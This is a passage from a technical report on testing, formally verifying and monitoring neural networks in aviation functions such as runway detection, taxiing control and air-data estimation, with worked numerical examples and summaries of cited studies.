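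These tests cover only the effects that the formulas reproduce. The fog formula leaves out halos around lights and water on the windscreen. If the developer also used it to create training images, the detector may have learned to handle the formula's version of fog rather than real fog, and a fair test would need real fog or a different program. The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes changes to an image at the level of pixels, domains, objects, scenes and scenarios. Adding noise changes only pixels, so it cannot show how the detector handles an added object, such as a vehicle parked on the threshold.

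### Searching for the mildest failing case

Raising one kind of degradation at a time misses failures that need several mild ones together. A search program can look for them by running a simulator, measuring how close each run came to failing, and using the result to choose the next conditions. If z stands for all the conditions in a run, m(z) for the safety margin and c(z) for how unusual the conditions are, the task is to

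minimise c(z) subject to m(z) < 0

One choice for c is the sum of the squared deviations of the conditions from their usual values, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the detector fails to detect the runway when visibility is three standard deviations worse than usual and everything else is ordinary (c = 9). It also fails when visibility is one standard deviation worse, the sun is 1.5 lower and the bank is one steeper (c = 4.25). If the conditions vary independently and follow bell curves, this combination is about 11 times as likely as the first case, although none of its conditions would be alarming alone.

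The cross-entropy method is one way to search. The program simulates 100 random cases, keeps the ten that came closest to failing, draws the next 100 near those, and repeats. Adaptive stress testing looks for a likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies it to a taxiing aircraft.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. The program may concentrate on one failing region and miss others. If the margin doesn't shrink as conditions approach a failure, guided search is little better than random search. A simulator also can't produce conditions that its designers left out, and some failures may come from its graphics, so engineers should try to reproduce important ones with a real camera.

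### Testing the whole control loop

The tests described so far can score each image separately. When a network helps to steer, however, its output affects where the aircraft goes and therefore the next image it receives. Most published work on this problem that uses an aircraft camera concerns taxiing, and much of it builds on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network. TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error in degrees. A conventional controller converts the two estimates into a steering command. The version of TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers.

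Researchers often use a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, taxiing at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. In *SAVER* (2024), the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated cross-track error and θ the estimated heading error. Suppose the network gets the position exactly right but always reads the heading 3 degrees too high. The aircraft settles into a straight path parallel to the centreline, where the steering angle is zero and the true heading error is zero but the reported one is 3 degrees. The formula then gives p = −0.44 · 3 / 0.74, or about 1.8 m to one side. If the error instead alternated between 3 degrees too high and 3 degrees too low, it would largely cancel out. Both networks have the same average error per image, so a test on separate images could not tell them apart.

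*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports tests of a network that Boeing gave to a team at Berkeley without describing its training images. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The team tested the network in the X-Plane simulator and, to get more varied situations, let the aircraft start up to 8 m off the centreline. In those runs, it had to get within 1.5 m in ten seconds and stay there until the end. Off-centre starts matter because well-steered runs produce few images from 5 m to the side. One bad estimate can take the aircraft to positions on which the network was trained less, and its next estimate may be worse there.

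In *SAVER*, a simulated aircraft started 5 m off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees and taxied 100 m while random noise corrupted every pixel. The researchers concluded that it did not meet the requirement of getting within 1 m of the centreline with at least 90% likelihood. They used 381 samples, enough to estimate a probability to within 10 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, which is a wide margin for a 90% requirement. If they subtracted this margin from the observed success rate, an aircraft that succeeded 95% of the time would also have failed the check, so the result does not show how poor the steering was.

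Simulating images is slow, so some researchers replace the camera and network with a simpler model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, giving 15 states, plus an error state for anything more than 8 m or 35 degrees off. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a similar division to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

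Such a calculation depends heavily on how errors follow one another. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three wrong readings in a row and 1% of readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given three readings are all wrong is one in a million. If glare makes each wrong reading 90% likely to be followed by another, the chance is about one in 120. The developer therefore has to estimate how long errors last, which requires continuous recordings rather than a shuffled set of test images.

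### Proving an output for every input in a range

All of these tests try a limited number of cases. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a stated range, even when there are infinitely many. A toy network shows how. Its input x is the sideways angle to the runway in degrees, its output y is a steering correction in degrees, and it has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂

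The requirement is that y stays between 0 and 1.2 for every x from 0 to 2. A verifier first calculates the range of each unit. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the requirement, because it allows h₁ to be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest, which can't happen.

The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 1, where h₂ switches on. Below that point, h₂ is zero and y = x, which runs from 0 to 1. Above it, y = x − (x − 1), which is always 1. Both halves meet the requirement, so the proof is complete. If either half had failed, the verifier would have returned a counterexample, meaning an input that violates the requirement. On larger networks, it may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

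The number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every unit. The small taxiing network used for adaptive stress testing has 32 such units and takes images of 8 by 16 pixels, partly so that verification would be quick. It still has up to 4.3 billion patterns, though range calculations rule out many of them.

Verifiers work best on functions with a few numerical inputs. Cofer reports that the verifier Marabou analysed a Boeing collision-avoidance network and confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found that the aircraft unintentionally failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

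The range of possible inputs from a camera is hard even to define, because no formula describes every picture of a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) addresses this in the taxiing problem with a second network that generates an image for each aircraft position. The researchers could then ask questions about positions, such as whether the aircraft can ever leave the runway. Such a proof covers only the images that the second network can produce.

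### How large the proved regions are

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) verified a Boeing landing network with about two million parameters. The network finds 16 points on the runway, including its four corners, in a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels, and a geometric calculation then gives the aircraft's position and attitude. The researchers chose 20 images at random and allowed up to three hours for each check. An image counted as robust if no permitted change moved any of the 16 points to another pixel.

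| Change | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise in every pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise in every pixel | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

(The published contrast formula would multiply the image by nearly zero, so these ranges are presumably deviations from a factor of one.)

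If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 of a camera's 255 grey levels, which could easily happen in flight. The verifier proved robustness to noise of only a few millionths of one level, far below the noise of any real sensor, and proved nothing at a quarter of a level. These results differ because a brightness change is a single number for the whole image, whereas noise can change 12,544 pixels independently. When Kouvaros and colleagues confined noise of 0.01 to squares around the points, the network was robust in all 20 images for squares of size 2, but in none for squares of size 64.

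The pass criterion counts a one-pixel shift as a failure, although the later position calculation might tolerate it. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) addresses this by certifying the points and the position calculation together. The criterion also compares each point with the network's own answer on the original image, so a point that was already wrong passes if it does not move. Because the sample is only 20 images, up to 14% of other images could plausibly fail even where all 20 passed.

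EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a function with fewer inputs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for maintenance crews on the ground. Collins also offered this problem to an annual competition for verification tools, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists three networks and three kinds of property:

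- Robustness, which means that small changes around a given input must not change the estimate too much.
- Monotonicity, which fixes the direction of change. More wear should not lead to a longer estimated life, for example. The tests shift an input by 5% to 20%.
- If-then rules, under which inputs within certain ranges must give a life within an expected range.

A simple robustness rule, such as the one in *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), lets the inputs vary by 5% and requires the output to stay between a lower and an upper limit. Proving the rule at one point covers a small box around that point. With six inputs, a box that extends 5% of each input's range in both directions fills a millionth of the domain, so 10,000 such boxes fill at most 1%.

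Kirov, Rollini and colleagues at Collins (2023) faced the same limit in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They replaced requirements on the whole domain with local ones around the points of the test set, and combined a fast but approximate proof method with simulations that search for violations. They did not establish how closely the local results approximate a proof for the whole domain, and left this to future work.

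The ForMuLA project showed that formal methods can provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a real aviation function. EASA concludes that the tools still need to scale better, especially to models with many inputs. Stefani and colleagues criticise the project's check of data coverage, which combined only mission pattern and operating environment and relied on visual inspection of the result.

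Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could present a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can discredit another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly on a fixed version of the software. An applicant has a similar problem when the aircraft's computer rounds differently from the verifier, and should prove the property with some margin.

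### Combining the methods

The MLEAP Consortium reached much the same view of formal proofs. With current technology, it found, engineers can mostly verify robustness only locally, except for some models with few inputs. It compared three families of methods before its experiments, with these results among others:

| Question | Statistical tests | Formal methods | Trials and expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
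| Is the trained model stable? | Suitable | Suitable | Limited confidence |
| Does it handle rare combinations? | Suitable | Together with statistical tests | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Does it rely on relevant features? | Not suitable | Together with expert review | Expert judgement |
| Which states can the system reach? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |

For the last row, the consortium wants a guarantee, while simulating the control loop many times only estimates how often an aircraft reaches a dangerous state. The consortium advises combining methods. For a runway detector, that might mean simulations to find weak conditions, proofs that brightness changes don't change its output abruptly under those conditions, and flights to check whether the simulated failures also happen in real flight. Most formal tools are still academic, and the consortium would consider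 relying on trials and expert review for low-criticality applications.

### A traffic cone detected as a helicopter

A model can also give right answers for a wrong reason, and this goes unnoticed until the reason no longer applies. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* recounts a case from the second study by EASA and Daedalean. A network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images had included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon is triangular, like a traffic cone.

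Explanation methods help engineers find which parts of an image led to the model's answer. In one of the simplest, a program covers a small square of the image, records how much the detection score drops, and repeats this across the whole image. If the model has mistaken a cone for a helicopter and the score drops sharply only when the square covers the cone's sloping sides, the model may be relying on the triangular shape. Engineers can test this by pasting a triangle into an image of an empty apron and by hiding the pylon in pictures of real helicopters. If adding the triangle raises the score and hiding the pylon lowers it, they should add helicopters of other shapes to the training data, along with cones labelled as background.

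*VeriX* (2022) adds a proof to this kind of explanation. It looks for a set of pixels such that no permitted change to the rest of the image can alter the network's answer. For a taxiing network, those pixels lay mainly on the centreline, the right cue for estimating the distance from it.

An explanation covers one answer to one image, and someone still has to judge whether the cue makes sense. It is most useful once engineers have a suspicious image. In the helicopter case, a false detection drew attention to the triangle, but if the test set had contained no cones, engineers would have had no reason to look. They can also look for wrong cues in correct answers, for example by covering the white threshold stripes in images where the runway detector succeeds. If it then misses most of the runways, worn or snow-covered paint is a condition to score separately.

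## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Developers cannot find every condition in which a detector fails before they deploy it, so they add monitors that check it during flight. A monitor can compare the measured flight conditions with the ODD, compare the image with the training images, or check whether the detector's answer makes sense. Researchers in system safety and in machine learning developed these checks separately, and many papers use "out-of-distribution detection" for both checks on the image and checks on the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the three as separate checks, because one can pass while another fails.

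| Situation on the approach | Conditions inside the ODD | Image like the training images | Output plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,000 m, a gust banks the aircraft to 14 degrees, and the detector still finds the runway | No | Yes | Yes |
| A replacement lens tints the picture yellow, and the detector still finds the runway | Yes | No | Yes |
| On an ordinary clear day, the system places the far end of the runway 184 m too close | Yes | Yes | No |
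| At 6,000 m, the system picks a parallel runway of the same size, 300 m to the side | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The picture taken in the gust resembles the training data because LARD v2's training images include banks of up to 15 degrees, seen from slightly farther out. Rejecting the tinted picture is a precaution, since the detector's output was correct. The picture of the parallel runway passes every check even though the aircraft is heading for the wrong runway, so the pilot has to notice the error or an independent source of position has to reveal it.

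An ODD monitor applies simple rules to measured values, so it is the easiest of the three to verify. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) describes flight tests at DLR in which this kind of monitoring appeared to help both performance and safety. But the monitor needs sensors other than the camera. Dario and colleagues assumed satellite positioning and inertial sensors, whereas the camera is the only external sensor in Daedalean's landing system. The other sensors also have errors, and near the edge of the ODD, a position error of 5 m can make the monitor report that the aircraft is inside the ODD when it is outside, or the reverse. The monitor can also check only the conditions that engineers have listed. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) raises this objection for perception functions in particular.

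### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

A basic monitor calculates a few properties of each training image, such as brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects a new image if any of these properties is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1% of values. Dario and colleagues adapted this method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). Engineers can explain every rejection, but the monitor would not reject an image of a closed runway marked with a painted cross, because the cross hardly changes these properties.

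Developers can screen for unfamiliar images using the confidence score that the detector already gives each box. They choose a threshold on validation images and discard boxes that score below it. However, an unfamiliar image can still get a high score. Discarding a box also leaves the same output as an image with no runway, so the rest of the system can't tell whether the runway was absent or the score was too low.

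Other monitors use the network's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers calculates for each image. The developer records these for the training images, calculates their average μ and their covariance matrix S (which describes how they vary together), and measures how far a new image's features z lie from the average:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with values of 1.5 and 1.5 has a distance of 1.5, while one with 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 6.7. A monitor that only recorded each feature's minimum and maximum would probably accept both. Dario and colleagues used minima and maxima, but they first sorted the features into groups and set separate limits for each group, which excludes some of the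 unusual combinations that a single set of limits would accept. They also used only features from correct detections, so the monitor checks for signs of error as well as novelty.

A developer can also run several detectors and reject an image if their boxes differ too much. This multiplies the computing time, and detectors trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* provides some encouraging evidence. Two YOLO detectors trained on the same LARD images showed no clear correlation in how well their boxes fitted the runway in each image. But both were very accurate on those images, so this doesn't show that their boxes would differ in fog.

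Many of these monitors learn from data, so they need training data and evidence of their own. Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their method for deriving an ODD because a learned detector would need another ODD to define where it works.

### Checking the corners against the shape of the runway

A satellite navigation receiver needs four satellites to find its position and the time. If it receives more, it can check whether all the measurements fit a single position, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, apply the same idea to the corners of a runway:

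1. A network predicts the image position of each of the four corners, with a standard deviation σ for each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit the corners best, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. The program projects the runway's known corners back into the image from that position.
4. It divides each gap between a predicted and a reprojected coordinate by σ, and adds up the squares. If the sum is above a limit, it rejects the prediction.

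(The published pseudocode has the final comparison the wrong way round.)

Four corners give eight coordinates. Estimating position and attitude uses six of them, leaving two degrees of freedom for the check. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the sum exceeds a limit T with probability e^(−T/2). Setting T to 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images.

The check therefore depends on calibrated uncertainties, meaning that errors are as large as the network predicts. Valentin and colleagues trained for this with a loss that, for a coordinate with error e, has the form

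ℓ = e² / (2σ²) + log σ

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 if the network predicts a σ of 1, 1.2 if it predicts 2 and 1.5 if it predicts 4. The loss is lowest when the predicted σ equals the size of the error.

The researchers used 10,093 LARD images for training and 1,261 for validation, each cropped to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. The average error was 0.8 pixels for the smallest network and 0.5 for the best, and the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The smallest network's uncertainties, typically about 1 pixel, were close to calibrated but about 20% too small, which would raise a planned false-alarm rate of 0.1% to about 0.8%. The errors would probably be larger at new airports, because the researchers split LARD's training images at random and those images show only 32 runways. They don't report the error in the aircraft's position in metres.

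To test the check, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in every validation image, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. This error is very large and changes the runway's shape. If all four corners lie 3 m too far left, the shape is unchanged, so the solver shifts its estimate of the aircraft's position by 3 m and the gaps stay small. They acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become correlated, and fails completely if the correlation is perfect. Using the 16 points in the Boeing landing network would help by leaving 26 degrees of freedom instead of two, but the check would still miss a sideways shift common to all the points.

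### Conformal prediction

The geometric check assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption because it calculates a margin directly from past errors. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration images that were not used in training, and measures how far the runway's true left edge lies outside the predicted box in each. The number is negative if the box already extends past the edge. For 90% coverage, the developer sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest, say 6 pixels. The system then moves the left side of every new box outwards by 6 pixels.

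If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, and so no more than 6 pixels. This holds for any detector, although a less accurate one needs wider margins. To cover all four sides at once, the developer can allow each side a quarter of the permitted 10% miss rate, or 2.5%, and use the 98th smallest error for that side as its margin.

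This is useful for a landing system because the second stage needs the whole runway inside the cropped image. The two detectors in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* scored about 97% and 98% mAP, but about 1% when a box also had to contain the entire runway. The researchers then enlarged the boxes by margins calculated for a coverage target of 70%. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a share of the box's size. Each side moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average. The mAP that requires full containment rose to between 53% and 57%.

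A target of 70% is far too low for a flight function. To reach 99.9% across all four sides, the method needs at least 3,999 calibration images, which is more than LARD's first test set contains. With only that many, each margin would equal the largest error seen in those images. Successive frames from one approach would not count as separate images.

The guarantee also holds only on average across images. If 5% of images show steep banks and the boxes cover the runway in only half of them, 92% coverage in the rest still gives about 90% overall. The guarantee applies only to runways the detector finds, because a missed runway has no box to enlarge.

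Conformal prediction's guarantee no longer holds when operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data. Suppose that in clear weather 10% of errors exceed 6 pixels and 32% exceed 3 pixels. If haze doubles every error, the 6-pixel margin covers only 68% of cases instead of 90%, and the calculation doesn't detect the change. Conformal prediction therefore can't replace a check for unfamiliar images, but it can set the threshold for one, as Christensen and colleagues did when they limited how many valid conditions their data-derived ODD would exclude.

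### Safety nets and where they apply

For some functions, developers can list every input on which the network is wrong. In their paper on safety nets, Christensen and colleagues did this for HCAS and VCAS, the two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks on every state in the original lookup tables and stored each state that got wrong advice, with the correct advice, in a smaller table. In flight, the program first looks for the nearest state in the smaller table and uses the network only if that state isn't there.

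The networks were right in 99.65% of states for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. With its corrections, HCAS takes up 4.76 MiB and VCAS 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it corrections. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. The system needs one answer per second, and a desktop processor produces one in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The combined system agrees with the original table in every listed state whatever the network's quality, because a worse network would only need a larger table of corrections.

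That guarantee doesn't cover states between the listed ones. HCAS lists bearings every 9 degrees, so it treats an aircraft 4 degrees to the right as straight ahead, whereas the original system interpolates between neighbouring states. An earlier safety net, which Christensen and colleagues review, also covered the states in between, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. The full specification allows speeds of up to 600 knots and would need about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

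A safety net requires a finite list of inputs and the right answer for each, so it can't be used for a runway detector. The number of possible images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than seven million digits, and nobody has a table of where the runway is in each. A safety net also doesn't check whether its inputs are accurate. If another aircraft transmits the wrong position, the system returns the correct advice for that position instead of the aircraft's real one.

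### Testing the monitor

Designers should test a monitor separately, on kinds of input they did not use to develop it. If they set its threshold with foggy images, for example, they should test it on glare, a dirty windscreen or approaches from another season. They have to count both the model errors it misses and the correct outputs it rejects, because a monitor could avoid missing any errors by rejecting every output.

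Dario and colleagues set their image monitor's limits from ordinary training images, then tested it on five kinds of image degradation that it had not been tuned on. With even the mildest random noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. Medium-strength frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the detector's error rate, from 20% to 39%, but the monitor rejected 19% of images, the same share as without any blur. The blur probably left the four image properties almost unchanged. The monitor based on internal features did worse in most of these tests and caught only 6% of errors under the strongest noise.

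They also tested all three monitors on 2,212 ordinary synthetic LARD images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box or overlapped the true box by less than 70%. The percentages below follow from their published results:

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
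| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| ODD and internal features | 27.7% | 37% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since the three together catch about half of all errors. But the three also reject 41% of images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of errors. Only the monitor on internal features did much better than chance, and adding the monitor on image properties to the other two made the accepted images no more reliable. The ODD monitor should be judged less harshly, because it has to reject images outside the ODD even when the detector is right. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and say that these reject too large a share of correct answers for a safety-critical system.

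A good detector rarely fails, so it is hard to prove that a monitor catches real failures. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of them, the monitor must catch all of about 300 independent failures. If the detector fails on one approach in 1,000, collecting that many failures takes about 300,000 approaches. Developers therefore create failures artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did with the 184 m shift, but the results apply only to failures of that kind.

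### What false rejections cost on each approach

At 30 frames a second, an approach yields about 2,400 frames. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of them would lose about 24 good frames per approach. To average one wrong rejection per 100 approaches, it could wrongly reject only one frame in 240,000.

A landing system can usually do without a single frame, since the aircraft moves less than 3 m in that time. Suppose it gives up only after 15 rejected frames in a row, or half a second. The effect of a 1% rate then depends on how the rejections fall:

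| Pattern of false rejections | Approaches with any rejected frame | Approaches on which the system gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | Practically all | Practically none |
| Bursts of one second | 55% | 55% |
| Whole approaches | 1% | 1% |

If the rejections come in bursts of 30 frames, each approach has 0.8 bursts on average, and each burst is long enough to make the system stop providing the function. If the rejections instead fill whole approaches, perhaps because of a low sun, an aircraft that makes four approaches a day loses the function about once every 25 days.

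Missed errors can also cluster. If a monitor catches 90% of frames with errors and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses 15 in a row is one in a million billion. If the same haze causes all the misses, the chance can be as high as 10%.

The monitors that Dario and colleagues tested wrongly rejected about 19% of the images inside the ODD, equivalent to about 460 frames per approach. The study scored each image separately, so its results don't show whether those frames would be scattered or consecutive. To find out, a developer has to run the monitor on continuous recordings and count the approaches on which it makes the system disengage and the approaches on which it accepts a run of wrong frames.

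## Models trained on recorded flight parameters

Airliners record hundreds of flight parameters, such as altitude, control positions and engine temperatures. Airlines copy them from a quick access recorder to monitor safety, and developers can train models on these time series much as they do on images. Every input has a name and a unit, so the operational design domain (ODD) is easier to write down than for a camera. Labels are often harder to get, because engines seldom fail and landings seldom go wrong. Crews on scheduled flights also use only a small part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres.

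| Function | Typical inputs | Label | Operating parameters that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed or angle of attack | Accelerations, rotation rates, attitude, control positions | Reading of a working probe at the same moment | Altitude, Mach number, mass, flap setting, wind |
| Remaining engine life | Altitude, Mach number, throttle, temperatures, shaft speeds, fuel flow | Flights left, counted back from the failure | Altitude, Mach number, flight length, wear |
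| Hard landing or unstable approach | Height, speed, pitch, throttle over the last part of the approach | Whether a recorded value crossed a limit | Aircraft type, mass, flap setting, wind |

### Estimating airspeed and angle of attack

A pitot tube measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. A small vane measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the airflow, which shows how close the wing is to stalling. Both are exposed to ice, insects and dirt. Airbus reported in 2020 that an obstructed pitot tube caused 44 of 55 cases of unreliable airspeed at take-off (cited in Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser, 2024, *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*). An estimate from other sensors could serve as a backup.

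Bang, Lerro and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Synthetic Air Data Estimation via Kalman-Aided Deep Learning Approach*, designed such a backup for ultralight aircraft, which have little room for spare probes. Their network has 11 inputs: roll and pitch, the load factors and rotation rates along three axes, and the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. They chose these inputs from the equations of motion and left out aerodynamic coefficients and dimensions because those stay constant. However, they also left out altitude and mass, which vary. At the same angle of attack, an aircraft flies about 16% faster at 10,000 feet than at sea level because the air is thinner, and about 10% faster if it is 20% heavier. A passenger can add that much weight to an ultralight, so a network trained only on solo flights could underestimate the airspeed unless the elevator position reflects the extra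 weight.

Choosing inputs by correlation is riskier. In the airline data behind *Machine Learning–Aided Synthetic Air Data System for Commercial Aircraft*, angle of attack, airspeed and outside air temperature all correlated most strongly with the position of the stabiliser, the tail surface that balances the aircraft. The stabiliser's position doesn't measure temperature, and the two probably correlate because both change over the course of a routine flight. A model that relied on this correlation would therefore estimate the temperature wrongly on an unusually warm day.

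*Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis* (Lima Lopes, 2026) describes two kinds of model trained at Airbus and the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS on about 100 hours of test flights of a single-aisle airliner. One estimates each probe's reading from the other sensors at a single moment, and the other uses a sequence of moments. If a probe's reading differs too much from the estimates, the system treats the probe as faulty and uses the estimates instead. Lima Lopes demonstrated this by simulating an angle-of-attack sensor that had lost sensitivity because of ice.

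This design compares the probe with an estimate, so it doesn't have to learn what each fault looks like. A detector trained on examples of faults may recognise only those types of fault. In the simulated flight-test data of *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020), a decision tree trained on one type of airspeed fault set its alarm threshold far too high for the other types, and almost always reported that no sensor had failed. If examples of some types are unavailable, the researchers advise training on the faults that are hardest to detect.

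Real flight data can also have the wrong mix of conditions. In his doctoral dissertation, Brandl reports that estimates from Smart-ADAHRS, a neural-network estimator, were less certain with flight data than with simulated data. Its developers recorded 18 test flights of a G70, a two-seat ultralight, in June 2017, and vanes on a boom provided the labels. The recordings contained roughly 10,000 moments of manoeuvring for every moment of steady flight. The estimated angle of attack in steady flight was therefore off by 1.03 degrees on average and 1.37 degrees at worst, compared with a target maximum of 0.5 degrees.

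The developers rebalanced the training data in two steps. One program found five-second windows in which the aircraft hardly turned, climbed or accelerated, fitted a formula to them, and generated 200 artificial points of steady flight. Another deleted records that nearly matched another record in every input, which cut the training set from 511,103 records to 13,248. The average error in steady flight fell to 0.41 degrees and the largest to 0.69, still above the target. On one test flight with manoeuvres, the limit containing 95% of errors fell from 2.43 to 1.48 degrees, but it rose on four of the seven flights reported, apparently those used for training.

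### A close fit that fails outside the recorded range

Suppose that in steady, level flight at a fixed mass, an aircraft's angle of attack in degrees is

α = 10,000 / V² − 4

where V is the airspeed in metres per second. A developer who doesn't know this formula fits a quadratic curve to recordings between 50 and 70 m/s. If the curve is exactly right at 50, 60 and 70 m/s, its other estimates are:

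| Airspeed | True angle | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m/s | −1.63° | −1.65° | −0.02° |
| 55 m/s | −0.69° | −0.67° | 0.02° |
| 40 m/s | 2.25° | 1.71° | −0.54° |
| 30 m/s | 7.11° | 3.90° | −3.21° |

Any test at speeds between 50 and 70 m/s would show errors below 0.03 degrees, even on new flights. At 30 m/s, the estimated angle of attack is more than three degrees too low, so the wing appears to be further from a stall than it is. A neural network can fail in the same way, and airline recordings contain almost no flight near the stall.

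The usual ways of splitting data don't show how a model performs in unseen flight conditions. In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) estimated speed and angle of attack from vibrations in a vehicle's skin during 16 wind-tunnel runs. They tested the network on an interval held out from the middle of each run. The average error was below 0.21% for speed and was 0.44 degrees for angle of attack. But the network had trained on the data on either side of each interval, so the test measured interpolation within a run. Withholding the fastest runs, or those at the steepest angles, would have tested extrapolation.

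Two other studies used more demanding splits. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) describes a model of how an aircraft behaves when it departs from controlled flight, built from 12 NASA flights. One test set contains 5,000 unused records from those flights and the other contains 5,000 from four different flights, so the difference between the two results measures how much performance drops on a new flight. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022) describes a detector of air-data faults and reserved all the real flight data for testing, along with simulated flights of an aircraft absent from the training data.

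### Physical equations and extra test points

One remedy is to build known physics into the model. If the developer in the example supplied 1/V² as the input, a straight-line fit to the same recordings would also be right at 30 m/s. This works only where the equation applies. The G70's wing produced no lift at about −6 degrees with the flaps up and at about −15 degrees with landing flaps, so the constant changes with the flap setting. Close to the stall, lift stops rising in proportion to the angle, so the equation no longer applies.

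Janakiraman and colleagues avoid aerodynamic coefficients altogether. Their method uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from equations with noisy measurements. In straight flight with the nose pointing directly into the airflow, the main equation is

dV/dt = a − g · sin θ

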